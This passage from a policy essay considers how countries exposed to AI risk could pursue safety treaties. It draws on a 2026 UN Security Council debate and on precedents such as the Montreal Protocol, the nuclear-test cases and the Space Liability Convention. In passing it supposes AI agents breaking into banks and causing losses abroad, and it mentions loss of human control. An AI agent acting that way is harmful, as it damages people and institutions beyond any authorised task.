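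| Half of each developer's risk comes from a common flaw | 5.9% | 4.9% | 2% |
| All the risk comes from a common flaw | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Less competition makes developers more careful | 9.6% | 5.9% | 0.5% |

Governments can get most of these gains without closing any developer. If a common standard brought all five developers to a risk of 0.5% each, the total would be 2.5%, almost as low as if four had closed and the fifth had carried on at 2%. The standard would also avoid leaving one company with a monopoly on a very powerful technology. The percentages are invented, so they can't show which row is closest to the truth, but they suggest that exposed countries should ask for enforceable standards before closures.

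### Why a small number helps

Inspectors could realistically station staff at five companies and visit their largest data centres. A single government can also act very quickly. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that US government action in June 2026 took two of the country's most capable AI models offline worldwide for 18 days. No government could switch off a comparable share of the world's coal plants. But Washington made the decision alone, and users in other countries had no say in losing or regaining access.

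Agreements among a few countries are also easier to sustain. Suppose, in a standard economic model of treaties, that each country that holds back loses 10 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. No country would hold back alone. Four could do so together, because each would lose 10 and gain 12. None of the four would leave, because the other three would then gain only 9 each and would give up too. A fifth member would leave, however, because the other four would carry on and it would still gain 12 without losing 10. The agreement would therefore have only four members, even in a world of 190 countries.

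Now suppose only two countries need to hold back, and each one's restraint is worth 6 to both. If both hold back, each gives up 10 and gains 12. If either leaves the agreement, the other does too, because it would be giving up 10 to gain 6. The agreement is therefore stable, and it includes both countries whose restraint is needed. But it fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will see little value in the other's restraint.

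### The American and Chinese positions at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted common rules and a global mechanism to oversee them.

The United States described itself as the leader in frontier AI and rejected international controls (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 2026). The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States would accept no "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead of restraining it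 (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took nearly the opposite position. He warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) adds that he asked for a global framework with broad support, a larger voice for developing countries and better systems for supervising AI and responding to emergencies. He also invited more countries to join the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up in Shanghai.

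Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts Trump's attitude even with Xi Jinping's. The White House is isolated, but not completely, since Russia told the Council that each state should decide its own controls. China also gives up little by taking its position while the United States refuses to negotiate. In the press accounts, Fu did not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories. Much of his speech defended countries' right to choose their own technology and attacked exclusive "small circles", a complaint that fits American restrictions on chip exports. He returned to this theme on 24 November, telling the Council that states should not stretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

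So China is a possible partner for exposed countries on access to AI and on a larger role for the UN, but it has promised them little on safety. Suppose four of the five developers in the example were American and one was Chinese. A treaty that made only the Chinese developer perfectly safe would leave a 7.8% risk, compared with 2% for one that made only the four American developers perfectly safe. But the US would be very unlikely to accept the second treaty while a Chinese rival stayed outside it.

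The American companies were more willing than their government. In *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, Swartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that voluntary restraint by companies was not enough. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to check each other's compliance.

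Some AI companies have supported safety rules, while few oil executives have asked for binding limits on oil. The AI companies may have mixed motives, since strict rules can also keep out smaller competitors. Their support still helps exposed countries, because it weakens the argument that safety rules are a foreign plot against American industry.

### Accumulative risk and open models

AI risk may have far more sources than five companies. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the most detailed case for this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which argues that AI risk can be accumulative as well as decisive. Many smaller harms could gradually weaken economies, governments and public trust, until a shock that a healthier society could have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gases, since each emission seems minor and the damage comes from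 the total.

The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, faked videos have ruined public debate, and governments watch their citizens constantly. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs, and smaller countries have to join one or risk isolation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer believe official information, and governments are too busy with unrest at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

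One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from Covid-19, so the example gives little support to the claim that a collapse would be permanent. The argument is stronger for catastrophes that humanity survives. A country with weak banks, little trust in its government and one power grid could suffer terribly from a series of AI harms that a richer country would absorb.

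Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring them sector by sector, much as financial regulators look for risks building up across banks, while keeping central control of the most advanced systems. This would be difficult, since banking supervisors had decades of data and still missed the 2008 crisis. Many of the harms in the story also come from governments that spy on their citizens, employers that replace staff and criminals who run scams, and some of these would be in exposed countries. Payment for accumulative risk would therefore have to be divided among many contributors, as it is for climate change.

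Open models spread the danger in another way. Suppose 10,000 groups download a model and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it. The total risk is about 9.5%, almost the same as from the five developers, but stopping any one group would make no measurable difference. Publishing the model turned a concentrated risk into a diffuse one, so the developer's decision to publish was the only point at which anyone could easily have prevented the danger.

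That makes open models awkward for exposed countries, which often want them. At the Security Council, Fu and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued for more open-source AI. Delangue warned of an imbalance between a few countries and the rest of the world, which free models do reduce. A reasonable compromise would be to publish models freely unless tests show they could help someone cause mass casualties.

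Former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio argues in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, that AI is more diffuse than nuclear technology, harder to verify and easy to spread once a capability exists as software. She therefore wants to combine regular national pledges, as in the Paris Agreement, with testing and verification borrowed from nuclear control. Pledges would suit the many ordinary uses of AI, but without such checks they would be too weak for the few developers at the frontier.

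### The Montreal Protocol

CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that shields people from ultraviolet light. Only a few dozen companies made them in the 1980s, and the American firm DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, rich countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later brought forward a complete phase-out to 1996.

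Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms a person each year got ten extra years to comply. China and India stayed out until governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Rich countries contribute according to the formula for the UN's budget. Donors and recipients have seven seats each on the fund's committee, and if it has to vote, a decision needs a majority in each group. The fund has approved more than $4 billion in projects.

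The Montreal Protocol worked well. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, every UN member has joined, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

The small number of CFC producers helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, but so did the incentives to take part. DuPont could sell substitutes for CFCs. An American government study in the 1980s found that the treaty's benefits to the United States, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, would be more than a hundred times its costs. The protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that did not join, which made staying out expensive.

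The trade ban is the part most worth copying for AI. Members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell chips to developers that rejected its safety rules, or to buy their services. This would work better against a new laboratory in a small country than against American companies, because so much of the industry is already in the United States. The fund is also a good model because it pays for prevention and gives recipients real power over its decisions. An AI version could pay for testing laboratories and secure hospital computers.

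The grace period would work less well for AI, because a single exempt developer could cause a catastrophe within the ten years. Poorer countries could get extra time to set up regulators or write reports, but not to secure a dangerous model.

AI also has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A company that gave up its riskiest models would need something safer that customers wanted just as much. Cheating on AI rules would also be harder to detect than cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, were rising again, and in 2019 air samples from South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. China tightened enforcement and the emissions fell. Satellites and electricity records can help locate a large data centre, but they can't show whether a model inside it can design a virus.

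### Nuclear tests in the Pacific

France began testing nuclear weapons in the air over French Polynesia in 1966, and fallout reached other Pacific countries. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). In June the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory while it considered the case. France refused to take part, tested anyway that summer, and withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in January 1974.

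During 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that atmospheric tests would end after that year's series. The court ruled in December that these statements legally bound France and left nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether the tests had been lawful. France moved its tests underground and continued until 1996. When New Zealand went back to court in 1995, the judges dismissed the request because the earlier case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

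Public pressure and the lawsuits probably both contributed to the French promise, and their effects are hard to separate. For AI, the useful part is the rule that a government can bind itself by a clear public statement. If an American president or the Chinese government promised never to let AI launch nuclear weapons, for example, other states could later hold that country to the promise. Exposed countries should therefore press for specific promises that also cover the obvious substitutes. Fu's appeal for all states to keep humans in charge of military decisions is too general to bind China. The rule does not apply to promises by companies.

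The Marshall Islands, by contrast, complained of damage that had already happened. The United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons there between 1946 and 1958, and one test in 1954 dropped radioactive ash on inhabited islands. In 1986, the islands became self-governing in association with the United States. Under an agreement that took effect that year, the United States provided $150 million in full settlement of all claims, and a special tribunal decided what individuals and communities should receive.

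The tribunal awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for lost and contaminated land, but had money for only a small part of it. The agreement let the islands ask Congress for more if new facts made the settlement clearly inadequate. They asked in 2000, and the US government said it had no legal duty to pay more. American courts rejected the islanders' lawsuits. The people of Bikini, where many of the tests took place, still cannot safely live there.

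A country harmed by AI could face the same offer of a quick fixed sum in return for giving up its claims. Accepting might be sensible after a bank hack with known losses, but it would be unwise after the release of a pathogen, when nobody yet knew how many people would die. Any settlement should let the victim reopen it. An independent body should then decide whether more is due, because Congress was in effect judging its own country's debt.

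In 2014 the Marshall Islands tried to prevent future harm by suing nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction, so the other six cases did not go ahead. In 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three without deciding whether those countries had failed to negotiate. It held that the Marshall Islands had not made its disagreement with each country clear enough before suing. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

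This was a harsh result for a small country, but the remedy is easy. Governments worried about AI could write now to the US and Chinese governments, naming the duty they believe each is neglecting and asking for a reply. The letters would not give any court jurisdiction over either country, but they would remove one excuse if a court ever had jurisdiction. They would also make it harder for officials to claim later that nobody had warned them.

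### The Space Liability Convention and Cosmos 954

The United States and the Soviet Union launched most satellites in the 1960s, and the debris could fall on anyone. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object into space must pay for any damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if the country took every precaution. The duty also falls on a country that pays for a launch or provides the site, and it covers launches by private companies. Both countries joined the convention, and China followed in 1988.

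On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area of wilderness. Canadian and American teams searched for months. The work cost Canada about C$14 million. Canada claimed roughly C$6 million of this, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Lawyers usually cite this as the only claim a state has made under the 1972 Space Liability Convention.

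Canada recovered only about a fifth of its costs, after three years, but it did so from a hostile superpower and without having to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. It was also lucky to have aircraft, radiation experts and an American ally to help find the pieces. A poorer country might not have known what the debris was. If Moscow had refused to pay, the convention offered only a claims commission, whose decision is binding only if both sides agree to that in advance.

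If the rule of payment without fault applied to AI, Australia would have had to show that an OpenAI agent caused its losses, but not that the United States had supervised the company badly, which is one of the hardest things to prove in its case. The responsible countries could include the developer's home country and any country where it trained or ran the system, so a company could not escape the rule by moving its computers. States would also need a public register of powerful agents and some way to identify them, because software is much harder to trace to its owner than a satellite is.

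The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict liability partly because each was flying satellites over the other's territory and both expected the claims to be small. The United States and China are similarly exposed to each other's AI agents, and might agree to pay for break-ins, damaged records and short power cuts. They would be far less likely to accept unlimited liability for a pandemic. A treaty limited to smaller incidents would still give Barbados a claim against the United States if an American AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank.
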